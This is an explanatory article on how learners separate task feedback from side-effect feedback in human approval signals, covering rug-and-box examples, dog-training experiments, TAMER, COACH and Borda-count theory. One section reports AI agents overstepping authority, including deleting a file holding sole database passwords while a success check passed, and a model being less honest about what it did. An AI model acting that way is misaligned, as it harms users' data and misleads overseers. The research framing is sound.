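# Telling task feedback from side-effect feedback in a single approval signal

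## Why a single disapproval can mean two things

In learning from human feedback, a branch of machine learning, a person teaches an artificial agent by judging what it does. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a video game or a language model with access to somebody's files. The person only has to watch and react, and doesn't need to be able to do the job or to write down beforehand what doing it well consists of. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares this to sports coaching, where a coach often can't match the athlete but can still give helpful comments.

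An approval signal is a person's judgement of an action that the agent has taken or proposes, given as approval, disapproval or a number. It is attractive because it takes the person little effort, but a bare disapproval does not explain what was wrong. The agent may have done the job badly, or it may have done the job well enough but damaged something along the way. These faults call for different corrections, yet the agent receives the same "no" for both. Deciding which fault the person had in mind is the problem of attribution.

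### Task reward, side effect and penalty

The standard formal description of such an agent is the Markov decision process. In a state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*. A reward function assigns a number to each transition. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. In the classical version, a designer writes the reward function before the agent starts. With human feedback, the agent receives a person's judgement of the action it chose in a given state.

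The task reward is the function that scores how well the agent does its assigned job. It is often narrow. For example, a delivery robot's task reward might count only time. The approval signal isn't limited in this way, because a person watching the robot reacts to whatever they care about. The criterion they used is part of the hidden context, which is everything that influenced their judgement but isn't passed on to the learner.

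A side effect is an undesired change to the environment that the task reward does not account for. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a driverless car that drives through puddles at full speed and splashes pedestrians. If only travel time counts, this is the best policy, and the car has made no mistake at its task.

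The splash is a side effect because the task reward leaves it out, so the boundary depends on how the designer specified the task. The same survey describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal mess and carried on with its cycle, smearing it around the house. The smear is a side effect if the task reward measures floor area covered, but it is bad cleaning if the reward measures how clean the floor is afterwards. The survey also lists driverless cars in Boston that stood still for gulls that would not move, which a passenger would more likely call slow driving than damage. Some complaints therefore fall on the boundary, and no method of attribution will sort those neatly.

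The side-effect penalty is a learned function that scores how bad an action's side effects are. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) builds it from two functions of a trajectory ζ, which is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them, and the environment *E*. *N*(ζ, *E*) gives the probability that a side effect occurs. *R*(ζ, *E*) gives the penalty for it, and also depends on a parameter θ for how much the user tolerates. For example, two owners can agree that a robot left a mark on the wall and disagree about whether it matters. *N* varies with the house and *R* with the person who lives in it, so a designer cannot settle either at the factory. This is the main reason to learn the side-effect penalty from feedback after the robot has arrived.

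### A box, a rug and three routes

The 2022 article illustrates the problem with a robot that has to push a box to a destination as quickly as possible. The robot's model includes everything that affects how long the task takes, but the designer overlooked what pushing a box does to a rug. The robot follows its model correctly, pushes the box across the rug and dirties it. This can happen even if the robot can detect the rug. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' experiments, the robot's state description includes the type of surface beneath it, but the surface doesn't affect the task reward. Each action takes one unit of time, and pushing the box over a delicate surface carries a penalty of 10 for severe damage and 5 for mild damage.

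Suppose a simpler room has three routes to the goal. The owner counts each step as 1 and a dirty rug as 8, and approves of a trip only if the total is 15 or less. Choosing a route counts as a single action.

| Route | Steps | Rug | Total cost | Owner's signal | What the owner minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, across the rug | 10 | dirty (8) | 18 | disapproves | the rug |
| B, round the rug | 14 | clean (0) | 14 | approves | nothing |
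| C, wandering | 20 | clean (0) | 20 | disapproves | the time |

The owner disapproves of route A because of the dirty rug. No route is shorter, and if the rug were clean, the owner would have counted 10 and approved. Route C harms nothing but takes too long. The robot gets one disapproval for each route and can't tell from the signal alone which problem caused it.

Suppose first that the robot takes route A and attributes the complaint to slowness. It already has the shortest route, so it looks for ways to cross the rug faster, such as longer pushes that cut the trip to 8 steps. The total is now 16 and the owner disapproves again, which the robot interprets as a reason to go even faster. At 7 steps the total reaches 15 and the owner approves. This approval reinforces the robot's mistaken interpretation, although the rug is as dirty as it was at the start. Route B would have kept the rug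 clean and produced a lower total.

Suppose the robot attributes the complaint about C to damage and learns a side-effect penalty of, say, 8 for the stretch of bare floor that C crossed. Later, the owner wants a box taken somewhere else. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses that floor, while a detour takes 13. The robot scores the direct route at 6 + 8 = 14, so it takes the detour and wastes seven steps. The owner approves of anything up to 15, and so approves of the detour. The approval signal will never reveal the mistake, and the robot will keep avoiding harmless floor.

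The reason for a disapproval matters when something changes. In the original room, a robot that only remembers "B good, A and C bad" will take B every time, which is correct. But if the owner sends the rug away for cleaning, A has a penalty of 10 and becomes the best route, and a robot that never learned what was wrong with A has no reason to go back to it.

Approval also doesn't show how serious a fault is. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that an owner may prefer some dirt on the rug to a trip that takes ten times as long. With the penalties above, a clean route of 100 steps would have a total penalty of 100, compared with 18 for A. The owner would disapprove of both, despite much preferring A.

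Their method for turning approval into a penalty depends on what the person is judging. They map an approved action to a penalty of zero and a disapproved one to a fixed penalty *k*, which they set to the largest penalty in the problem. This works in their experiments because the simulated person judges only side effects. A strict judge rejects every action that causes one, while a lenient judge rejects only those that cause severe ones. If an owner also objected to dawdling, this assumption would fail, and C's bare floor would receive the full penalty *k*, just as the rug does.

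### Agents that finish the job and overstep

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was better than its predecessors at completing hard tasks from end to end, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model also pushed ahead without asking for permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". Only laziness is a complaint about the task, so a model that mistook a complaint about overstepping for one about laziness would push even harder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior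 Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark case much like the rug example. A coding agent gets a casually worded request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the last is an old backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live database. Anthropic's Claude Code deleted all five. The automatic check for success passed because the rubbish was gone, and a test that scored only the finished task would have given the run full marks. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the request didn't spell out what it was allowed to touch, and in none when it did.

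*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often agents fail at a task and how often they overstep. The study gave 286 office, household and programming tasks to 24 combinations of language model, reasoning effort and surrounding software, for a total of 6,864 runs. It judged separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything the instruction had not authorised. Completion and overstepping rates were uncorrelated across the 24 combinations. Of all runs, 17.6% completed the task but overstepped, about 6.3% stayed within bounds but left the task incomplete, and 1.5% overstepped and left the task incomplete. If a user disapproved of every faulty run without giving a reason, about seven in ten disapprovals would concern overstepping alone and about one in four would concern the task alone, so a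 learner that treated them all as complaints about poor work would be wrong most of the time.

Those proportions will not carry over to everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues built each task around a known way of overstepping. Overstepping is also not quite the same as causing a side effect, since an agent that reads a private file without permission changes nothing in the environment. But their opening case is similar to the rug example. A user asks which e-mails could be deleted, and the agent deletes some of them while making the list.

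### Three places to keep the complaints apart

A designer can separate complaints about the task from complaints about side effects in the question the person answers, in the function fitted to the answers, or in the rule that chooses actions. Separating them at one of these stages does not guarantee that they will be separate at the next.

The earliest place to separate the two meanings is the question the owner is asked. If it is "Was that acceptable?", the answer is no for both A and C. If the owner is instead asked "Did it take too long?" and "Did it spoil anything?", the answers are no and yes for A, yes and no for C, and no to both for B. This gives the learner a separate signal for each problem, but the owner has to make twice as many judgements. It also relies on people answering the question they were asked, and what people mean when they disapprove has to be found by experiment.

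Single-channel learning fits one function or policy to all approval signals, whatever prompted them, so a designer who asks two questions but pools the replies loses the distinction between task and side-effect feedback. A robot that hears only approve or disapprove may still fit a separate side-effect penalty if it knows how many steps each route took and can work out which disapprovals the steps explain. Saisubramanian and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the functions separate: users find it easier to understand and control the trade-off, and learning about side effects cannot corrupt the part of the model that deals with the task. Suppose the owner swaps the rug for a washable mat and now counts the dirt as 2. Route A then totals 12, which is better than B. A robot with a separate penalty has to change only one number, while a robot with a single fitted function needs a new round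 of approvals to learn that A is now better.

Even a robot that has learned both functions perfectly can take only one route, so it needs a rule for choosing. Route A takes 10 steps and has a penalty of 8, B takes 14 steps with no penalty, and C takes 20 steps with no penalty. The steps and the penalty need not be in the same unit, since one measures time and the other might be the cost of a cleaner, and the owner's figure of 8 already sets an exchange rate between them. The rule can subtract a multiple of the penalty from the task reward, limit the penalty, or rank one objective above the other, as the 2022 article does for the rug with some slack allowed on the task. Any sensible rule rejects C, because B is just as clean and six steps shorter. The choice between A and B depends on the rule. A robot that puts speed strictly first drives over the rug even though it knows the owner disapproves,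 while one that uses the owner's exchange rate goes around it.

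## How people use approval and disapproval when training

Researchers study what people mean by approval and disapproval by having them train a simulated learner and recording every reaction. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment closest to the example of the box and the rug. In this experiment, called the Garden-Path task, a dog takes the place of the robot and a garden takes the place of the rug.

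### A dog, a path and a garden

The dog lived on a three-by-three grid of tiles, with a house in the top right corner. A path to the house ran from the bottom left corner up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles were garden. Participants had to teach the dog to go into the house along the path, without entering the garden. After each move, they chose a reaction on a slider. It ran from a mild but uncomfortable shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers coded the reactions from −1 to +1.

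In experiment 1, Ho and colleagues recruited 39 people online, who each judged 24 isolated moves covering every possible step from every tile. A different dog made each move, so no dog had a history that could affect the judgement. The researchers then grouped the participants by how similar their reactions were, which gave two groups of 17 and left five people over.

The first group rewarded steps that were correct for the task and punished steps that were not. The second group based their feedback on where the dog was, rewarding it for being on the path even when it was walking away from the door. Few people in the second group had misunderstood the task, because 12 of the 17 had mentioned going to the house when asked beforehand what the dog should learn. Perhaps they wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later. The researchers repeated the grouping for a 2019 journal article,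 using a different measure of similarity. The same two patterns appeared, but the groups had 15 and 16 members with eight people left over, so the sizes are approximate.

Both groups scolded a dog that stepped into the garden, so that scolding doesn't reveal which kind of trainer gave it. A dog walking backwards along the path does. The wandering route C plays the same part in the room with the rug:

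| Route | Owner who judges the whole trip | Owner who judges only the floor |
|---|---|---|
| A, across the rug (10 steps) | disapproves | disapproves |
| B, round the rug (14 steps) | approves | approves |
| C, wandering (20 steps) | disapproves | approves |

Suppose the owner still gives a dirty rug a penalty of 8 but reacts only to the floor, while the robot assumes that the owner judges the whole trip. The robot infers from the approval of C that a total of 20 is acceptable. To explain why the owner rejected A, which has only 10 steps, the robot must set the penalty for the rug above 10. It therefore overestimates how much the owner minds the dirt and will take detours the owner would think too long.

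The instructions mentioned the garden, so damage to it is not quite a side effect. Participants knew the flowers were part of the job, whereas the owner of the rug may not think about the rug until it is dirty. The experiment is therefore close but indirect evidence of how people react to damage on the way to a goal. It does show that people with the same instructions and the same slider can judge by different criteria.

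### The loop through the garden

Most participants also gave rewards that would have ruined the training of a standard reinforcement-learning agent, which treats each reaction as reward to maximise. Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for a correct step, −0.5 for a wrong one and +1 for entering the house. The direct route earns 2.5 and ends the day. But after the third step the dog can turn down into the garden and come back to where it started:

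| Step | Move | Dog arrives on | Reaction | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | up | path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | right | path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | down | garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | down | garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | left | path, at the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

Each lap adds 1.0 to the dog's total, because the praise for progress outweighs the scoldings for the two garden tiles it tramples. The dog gets 3.5 if it goes into the house after one lap and 4.5 if it goes in after two, so a dog with unlimited time has no reason to go inside.

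This works only if the dog cares enough about later rewards. Reinforcement learning represents this with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, and multiplies a reward's value by γ for each step the agent waits. With γ at 0.99 and the reactions above, running endless laps is worth about 17 and going straight home is worth about 2.5.

In experiment 1, the six reactions along this loop added up to +1.20 on average, and Ho and colleagues report that the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. The second group's reactions were even easier to exploit, because a dog could earn praise by walking back and forth on the path without touching the garden.

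Participants could have prevented this with the slider they had, either by using two full shocks to cancel four mild praises or by rewarding only the last step, which would have left the dog no rewards to collect on the way. About nine in ten said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, so they did not think dogs were too short-sighted to follow the rewards. Yet only one of the 39 participants reacted in a way that suited a reward-maximising dog.

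In experiment 2, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. They believed it was responding to them, but the researchers had fixed its movements in advance. The dog moved at random for the first two days, improved up to the fifth, made no mistakes on the sixth and seventh, and walked the loop on the eighth. Participants gave the loop +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

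Rewards for correct steps also shrank as the dog improved, which fits the smaller figures. In a later version with 41 people, the dog had seven faultless days before it walked the loop. People still rewarded the correct steps, but the average total was +0.19, which is not distinguishable from zero. This particular loop may therefore stop earning a positive total if training goes well for long enough.

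*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) uses the term "diminishing returns" for a trainer's habit of gradually reducing praise for a good action as the agent adopts it. The owner might praise the first trip along route B warmly and the tenth hardly at all. A robot that treated each reward as a measure of the route's quality would conclude that B had become worse and might look for something it had damaged. The same paper describes a scheme in which the trainer rewards a poor action because it improves on earlier behaviour, then punishes it once the agent can do better. After several dirty rugs, an owner might approve of C because the robot went round the rug, then disapprove of C a week later.

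### Signals and incentives

A trainer who creates a profitable loop may simply not be thinking of praise as something for the dog to collect. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), compare two ways in which a learner can treat a reaction. In the first, the reaction is an incentive, and the learner works out the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*:

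*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *f* + γ*f*₁ + γ²*f*₂ + …

Here *f* is the reaction to the current action, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the later reactions if the learner makes the best choices from then on. The loop is attractive because those later reactions are positive.

In the second, the reaction is a signal about what the trainer wants. The learner considers the possible target policies π and uses the history *h* of actions and reactions to judge how likely each one is:

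*P*(π | *h*) ∝ *P*(π) · ∏ *P*(*f*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, π)

*P*(π) is how likely the policy seemed before any feedback. The product, taken over all the moves so far, measures how well the policy explains the reactions to them. Praise for going up from the start makes every policy that goes up from there more likely, and a scolding for entering the garden makes policies that enter it less likely. A second round of praise only confirms what the learner already believed, so the learner gains nothing by repeating the lap.

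Mixing physical and verbal reactions on one slider might have affected the result, because a shock looks like an incentive and a scolding looks like a message. Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a slider with only physical reactions, from a shock to a biscuit, and 40 others a slider with only verbal reactions, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. In the first group, 36 people gave reactions that contained at least one profitable loop, as did 35 in the second.

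They then let people train algorithms that actually learned. Each of three versions of this experiment had 180 participants, divided among six algorithms. Four algorithms maximised reward, and two treated people's reactions as signals. Simulations had shown that all six could learn the whole task from a trainer who punished steps into the garden or backwards and gave a large reward only for entering the house. The human trainers taught the two algorithms that treated reactions as signals well, but they often failed with the reward-maximisers, which stayed near the house collecting praise without going in. Participants didn't reduce their praise for intermediate steps when this happened. Reward-maximisers that could plan ahead were generally harder to teach than the others, because they were better at finding loops that earned a net reward.

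In all three versions, people taught every kind of learner to avoid damage by staying on the path. The reward-maximisers, however, did not learn to finish the job by reaching the house.

One version closely resembles the rug example. The learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex who liked playing in mud, and he had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on a white carpet that was hard to clean. The results were much the same as with the dogs, though here too the instructions mentioned the carpet.

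These experiments make it very unlikely that people use praise purely as an incentive, but it is less clear what people do instead. Participants who kept rewarding a dog that walked in circles may have been insisting on their message, or they may not have seen how to stop it within ten short game days. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that people may mix signals and incentives in many settings. Either explanation is a reason not to design a learner that treats a person's reactions as points to be added up.

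### Working out the reason behind a signal

A learner who treats a reaction as a signal must still work out what it was about. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that people can often do this because they understand plans. In their example, a toddler climbs on a chair from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a shiny object on it, which his mother knows is a butcher's knife. She punishes him while he is still on the chair. If he treats the punishment merely as an unpleasant consequence, he learns to avoid the chair. If he treats it as information about the value of his action, he can ask why he is being punished, notice that the chair would let him reach the counter and then the object, and infer that the object is the problem.

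The owner of the rug might also object when the robot turns the box towards the rug, before any dirt has reached it. If the robot attributes the disapproval to the turn itself, it will learn to avoid a harmless movement. It has a chance of finding the real reason if it considers what would have happened next, can predict the dirt, and has some idea that people dislike it.

The two interpretations also differ once the trainer leaves. If praise was the robot's only reason to go round the rug, going round loses value when the praise stops, whereas a robot that took the praise as information has no reason to change, because nobody has told it that it was wrong. Ho and colleagues offer this as a theory of how learning from feedback ought to work. They call the evidence that people have the necessary abilities circumstantial, and much of it comes from studies of how children imitate adults.

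Looking for reasons can also mislead a learner, as the 2019 experiments showed. One of the two signal-reading algorithms started by treating every policy as equally likely. The other assumed that the trainer's wishes depended on the tiles, each worth −1, 0 or +1. The second learned more slowly when the learners were dogs. After praise for walking along the path, it gave more weight to the possibility that path tiles were valuable in themselves, when they were only a harmless way to the house, and it needed further feedback to correct this.

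### Silence, guidance and encouragement

Trainers differ in when they react as well as what they judge. The user studies in *Learning Something from Nothing* found that people did not always respond to an action, and that some were more likely to give explicit reward than explicit punishment, while others did the reverse. The meaning of silence therefore depends on the trainer. Silence after route B is approval if the owner speaks up only when something is wrong, but silence after A or C is disapproval if the owner praises good trips and otherwise says nothing.

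In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built two algorithms that treat each reaction, including silence, as evidence that depends on both the behaviour the person wants and how that person trains. In user studies, both learned faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a number. The task was a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a situation and chooses one action, and the choice doesn't affect what comes next. The learner therefore can't collect praise by repeating a loop of actions, and there is no question of which earlier step a complaint was about. Loftin and colleagues obtained similar results in tasks with a sequence of decisions, but with simulated trainers. Their approach can interpret silence as a yes or a no, but the robot still has to find out whether a no was about the task or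 a side effect.

People may give approval or disapproval for reasons other than judging past behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants could send a positive or negative message of any strength at any time, and could click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions called the messages feedback. Sophie's learning algorithm, a standard reward-maximiser, did not use the clicks and applied every message to the whole situation.

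Many participants used the clicks to tell Sophie what to do next. For eight people, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object Sophie had last used. The clearest sign was that 15 of the 18 participants praised an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf, before Sophie had done anything useful with it. A reward-maximiser applies such praise to whatever the robot has just done, which may have nothing to do with the bowl or tray.

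The messages were also mostly positive, averaging 69.8% across participants. Most people already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes, so her improvement does not explain this. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have been encouraging her, or may have given up on negative messages because she didn't seem to react to them. In either case, a trainer can react mildly, or not at all, to an action they disliked. An owner who wants to encourage the robot might approve of route A because the box arrived, and say nothing about the rug.

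Clicking gave people a simple way to show what a message was about, but many used clicks for guidance and stopped when they saw no effect. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that it could use guidance, and in a second user study it learned significantly better on several measures. Sorting messages by purpose can therefore help a learner, but feedback and guidance are distinguished by timing, which doesn't separate complaints about the task from complaints about damage.

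## What a learner absorbs from a single mixed signal

TAMER and COACH are the classic methods of single-channel learning, which trains one function or policy on every signal. They differ in what they assume a signal measures.

### TAMER predicts the signal

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". They assume that the trainer's reactions follow a function *H*(*s*, *a*), which gives the signal the trainer would send for action *a* in state *s*. The agent builds an estimate of this function, *Ĥ*, by repeating four steps:

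1. It checks whether the trainer has sent a signal since the last step. If not, it learns nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.
2. If there is a signal *h*, it subtracts its own prediction from *h* to get the error.
3. It moves its estimate by a fraction of the error.
4. In the new state, it takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

The agent uses no reward from the environment and doesn't add up future signals, so it has no reason to walk the garden loop. Knox and Stone expect an attentive trainer to consider an action's long-term effects before reacting to it.

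Suppose the owner of the rug gives each trip a number, which is its total cost with a minus sign. The robot starts by predicting 0 for every route, corrects half of each error and breaks ties alphabetically. Its first six trips go like this:

| Trip | Route | Predicted signal | Owner's signal | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | −18 | −9 |
| 2 | B | 0 | −14 | −7 |
| 3 | C | 0 | −20 | −10 |
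| 4 | B | −7 | −14 | −10.5 |
| 5 | A | −9 | −18 | −13.5 |
| 6 | C | −10 | −20 | −15 |

The robot then takes B three times, tries A once more, and takes B on every trip from the eleventh onwards. It has learned the right route after dirtying the rug three times. Its last predictions are −15.75 for A and −15 for C, so it ranks C above A, although the owner prefers A. Knox and Stone accept that, with so few signals, *Ĥ* may never match *H*. Ideally *Ĥ* ranks the actions in the same order as *H*, but the robot can choose well as long as *Ĥ* ranks the best action first.

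When actions come faster than people can react, TAMER divides each signal among the recent actions. Knox and Stone weight each action by the probability that the trainer was reacting to it, using a curve of human response times that is zero for the first 0.2 seconds. TAMER can therefore estimate when a fault occurred, but it has no similar step for working out what the fault was.

The method learns quickly. Nine people trained agents to play the computer game Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The best algorithms that learned without a trainer reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. *Deep TAMER* (2017) describes a version with a neural network, which people trained to play the Atari game Bowling in 15 minutes. Most of its agents played better than their trainers. Knox and Stone told their Tetris trainers to aim for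 the highest score, and Bowling is also a game with a score. These experiments don't test what happens when a trainer objects to both poor work and damage.

### COACH compares with current behaviour

TAMER works best if *H* stays the same during training. Knox and Stone suspected that it changes, because trainers probably expect more as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tests this with a task much like the rug example. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. For two rounds, each dog either walked straight through the green, took a clean but unnecessarily long detour, or took the shortest clean route. In the third round, every dog took the long detour.

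Participants reacted to the first step of that detour on a scale from −50 to +50. The median reaction was +24 if the dog had previously walked through the green, −23.5 if it had already been taking the long detour, and −18 if it had been taking the shortest clean route. The same clean but slow step therefore drew praise from people who had seen the dog do worse and disapproval from the others.

The paper's algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), treats a signal as a comment on how an action compares with what the agent usually does. The advantage function expresses this:

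*A*^π(*s*, *a*) = *Q*^π(*s*, *a*) − *V*^π(*s*)

*Q*^π is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and then follows its current policy π. *V*^π is what it can expect if it follows π from the start. In the example, choosing a route is a single action, so *V*^π is the average score of the routes the robot usually takes. If the owner's signals match the advantage, they depend on the robot's habits:

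| Robot's usual route | Signal for A | Signal for B | Signal for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (−18) | 0 | +4 | −2 |
| B (−14) | −4 | 0 | −6 |
| C (−20) | +2 | +6 | 0 |

A robot that usually wanders along C gets +2 for crossing the rug, because crossing saves ten steps and the dirt subtracts only 8. The owner's praise doesn't mean the dirt is acceptable.

COACH uses the signal *f* to adjust the policy directly:

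Δθ = α · *f* · ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, and α is the size of the adjustment. The gradient ∇π is the change in θ that would make the action more likely. A positive *f* moves the policy in that direction, and a negative *f* moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(*s*, *a*) compensates for the robot getting less feedback on actions it rarely takes.

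*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage. People's feedback only partly fits that condition. Repeating a usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet participants scolded dogs for it. If their feedback had equaled the advantage, they would have been harshest with dogs that had known the shortest clean route, but they didn't react significantly differently to those dogs than to dogs that had always taken the detour. Perhaps they compared each dog's behavior partly with what it had done before and partly with what they wanted.

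COACH still has a practical benefit over TAMER when praise varies in strength. In one demonstration, the researchers trained a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With TAMER, they first taught it to stay by giving it many rewards in quick succession. Later, when it correctly stayed in front of both objects, they gave it a single reward, and it drove forward. The weaker reward had lowered the reward it predicted for staying below the reward it predicted for driving. COACH avoids this because any praise makes the action more likely.

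A drawback of COACH is that it keeps even less information about the owner's reasons than TAMER does, because it learns a habit of taking B rather than a score for each route. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a neural-network version that accepts only −1, 0 and +1, so a robot that usually takes C would get the same +1 for A as for B. It would learn that B is better than A only after its habits had changed.

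### Why the two parts cannot be recovered

Suppose the owner's signal is the task reward *R* minus the side-effect penalty *P*, so that *H* = *R* − *P*. Take any function *g* that assigns a number to each action in each state, and add it to both parts:

(*R* + *g*) − (*P* + *g*) = *R* − *P* = *H*

The new pair produces exactly the same signals as the old one. Since *g* can be any function, infinitely many pairs fit, and the signals give the learner no way to choose between them. Here are three that fit the owner's signals:

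| Route | Signal | Owner's actual view | Only slowness matters | Only damage matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −18 | −10 − 8 | −18 − 0 | 0 − 18 |
| B | −14 | −14 − 0 | −14 − 0 | 0 − 14 |
| C | −20 | −20 − 0 | −20 − 0 | 0 − 20 |

In the last three columns, the first number is the task reward and the second is the penalty. A thousand more trips would produce the same three signals, and all three explanations would still fit perfectly. Replacing the numbers with approval and disapproval, or with COACH's comparisons to current behaviour, doesn't help, because the learner could calculate all of these from *H*, so they add no information. A preference for simple explanations might make things worse, because the explanation that only slowness matters needs one function instead of two.

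The missing information matters once the owner's priorities change. Suppose the owner is no longer in a hurry and a new bookcase blocks route B. Route C now has no drawback for the owner, while A still has a penalty of 8 for the dirt. A robot that has learned only the totals still drives across the rug, because A's total of 18 is lower than C's 20. A robot that had learned a separate penalty for dirt could set the weight on time to zero and choose C immediately.

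The proof depends on *g* being completely free. If the designer already knows the task reward, *R* is fixed and *P* follows from the signals.

A learner that knows the two criteria behind a person's approval can still have trouble working out how much each one counts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers a learner that knows two qualities of each response, such as truthfulness and obedience to instructions, and must find the weight a person gives to each. Only comparisons in which the two qualities favour different responses can reveal the weight. These make up half of all comparisons if the qualities are unrelated, but only about 14% if their correlation is 0.9, according to the paper's formula. With so few, a handful of unusual judgements can distort the estimate. A robot would have the same difficulty in a house where the dirty routes were usually also the slow ones.

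### Comparisons and the Borda count

Developers of language models often ask people which of two responses they prefer. They fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model usually assumes that the chance of someone preferring *a* to *b* depends on the difference between their scores *u*:

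P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*))

If every comparison reflects a person's overall judgement, the scores rank the options by total value, and the learner has the same problem as before. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study judgements that depend on hidden context, such as who made the comparison or which criterion they used.

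They prove that the reward model then ranks options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against each option in the list, with a comparison against itself counting as one half. In the proof, when the scores fit the data best, the number of wins the model predicts for each option equals the number it had, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing without limit. An option with more wins must therefore have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

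Now suppose the owner compares pairs of routes, judging only speed in a fraction *t* of the comparisons and only damage in the rest. A is faster than B, and B is faster than C. B and C do equal damage, and both do less than A. A therefore beats each of the others with probability *t*. B beats A with probability 1 − *t* and beats C with probability (1 + *t*)/2.

| Share judging speed | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Borda count of C |
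|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

A comes first whenever *t* is greater than 0.6. This calculation doesn't include the penalty of 8, so the result would be the same however much damage crossing the rug did. The opposite error is also possible. If the owner counted the dirt as only 1, A would have a total of 11 and would be the best route, but a robot trained with *t* at 0.5 would still go round the rug.

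Bad options also affect the ranking. With only A and B, A wins if *t* is above 0.5. Adding C raises the threshold to 0.6, because B can then win comparisons even when the owner is thinking about speed. With ten clean, wandering routes like C, the threshold is about 0.86. A designer could therefore change whether the robot crosses the rug by adding routes that nobody would want it to take.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. If one member of the household judged speed and another judged damage, the second could claim to prefer B to C every time, although both are equally clean. That would raise the threshold from 0.6 to two thirds, which could be enough to save the rug.

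Another of their theorems shows that no method can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons like these. Their proof uses two options and two situations that produce identical data. For example, suppose the owner of the rug or the washable mat compares A with B, judging by speed half the time and by damage the other half. A is always four steps faster. On damage it is worse by 8 with the rug and by 2 with the mat. On average, A is therefore worse than B by 2 with the rug and better by 1 with the mat. But A wins half of the comparisons in both cases, so a learner that gives the same answer for the same data must be wrong about one of them. This is a greater loss than in the previous section, where the robot at least had the totals.

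Numerical ratings preserve more information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting scores to ratings by least squares gives the correct average for each option. If the owner randomly rated either speed, as the number of steps, or damage, as the amount of dirt, A would come first only when *t* was above 0.67. With a penalty of 80 instead of 8, the threshold would be 0.95, so the severity of the damage would affect the ranking. TAMER ignores zeros, so it would not get this benefit if the owner rated a clean floor as 0. It would learn from every complaint about B's length but not from the times B left the floor clean.

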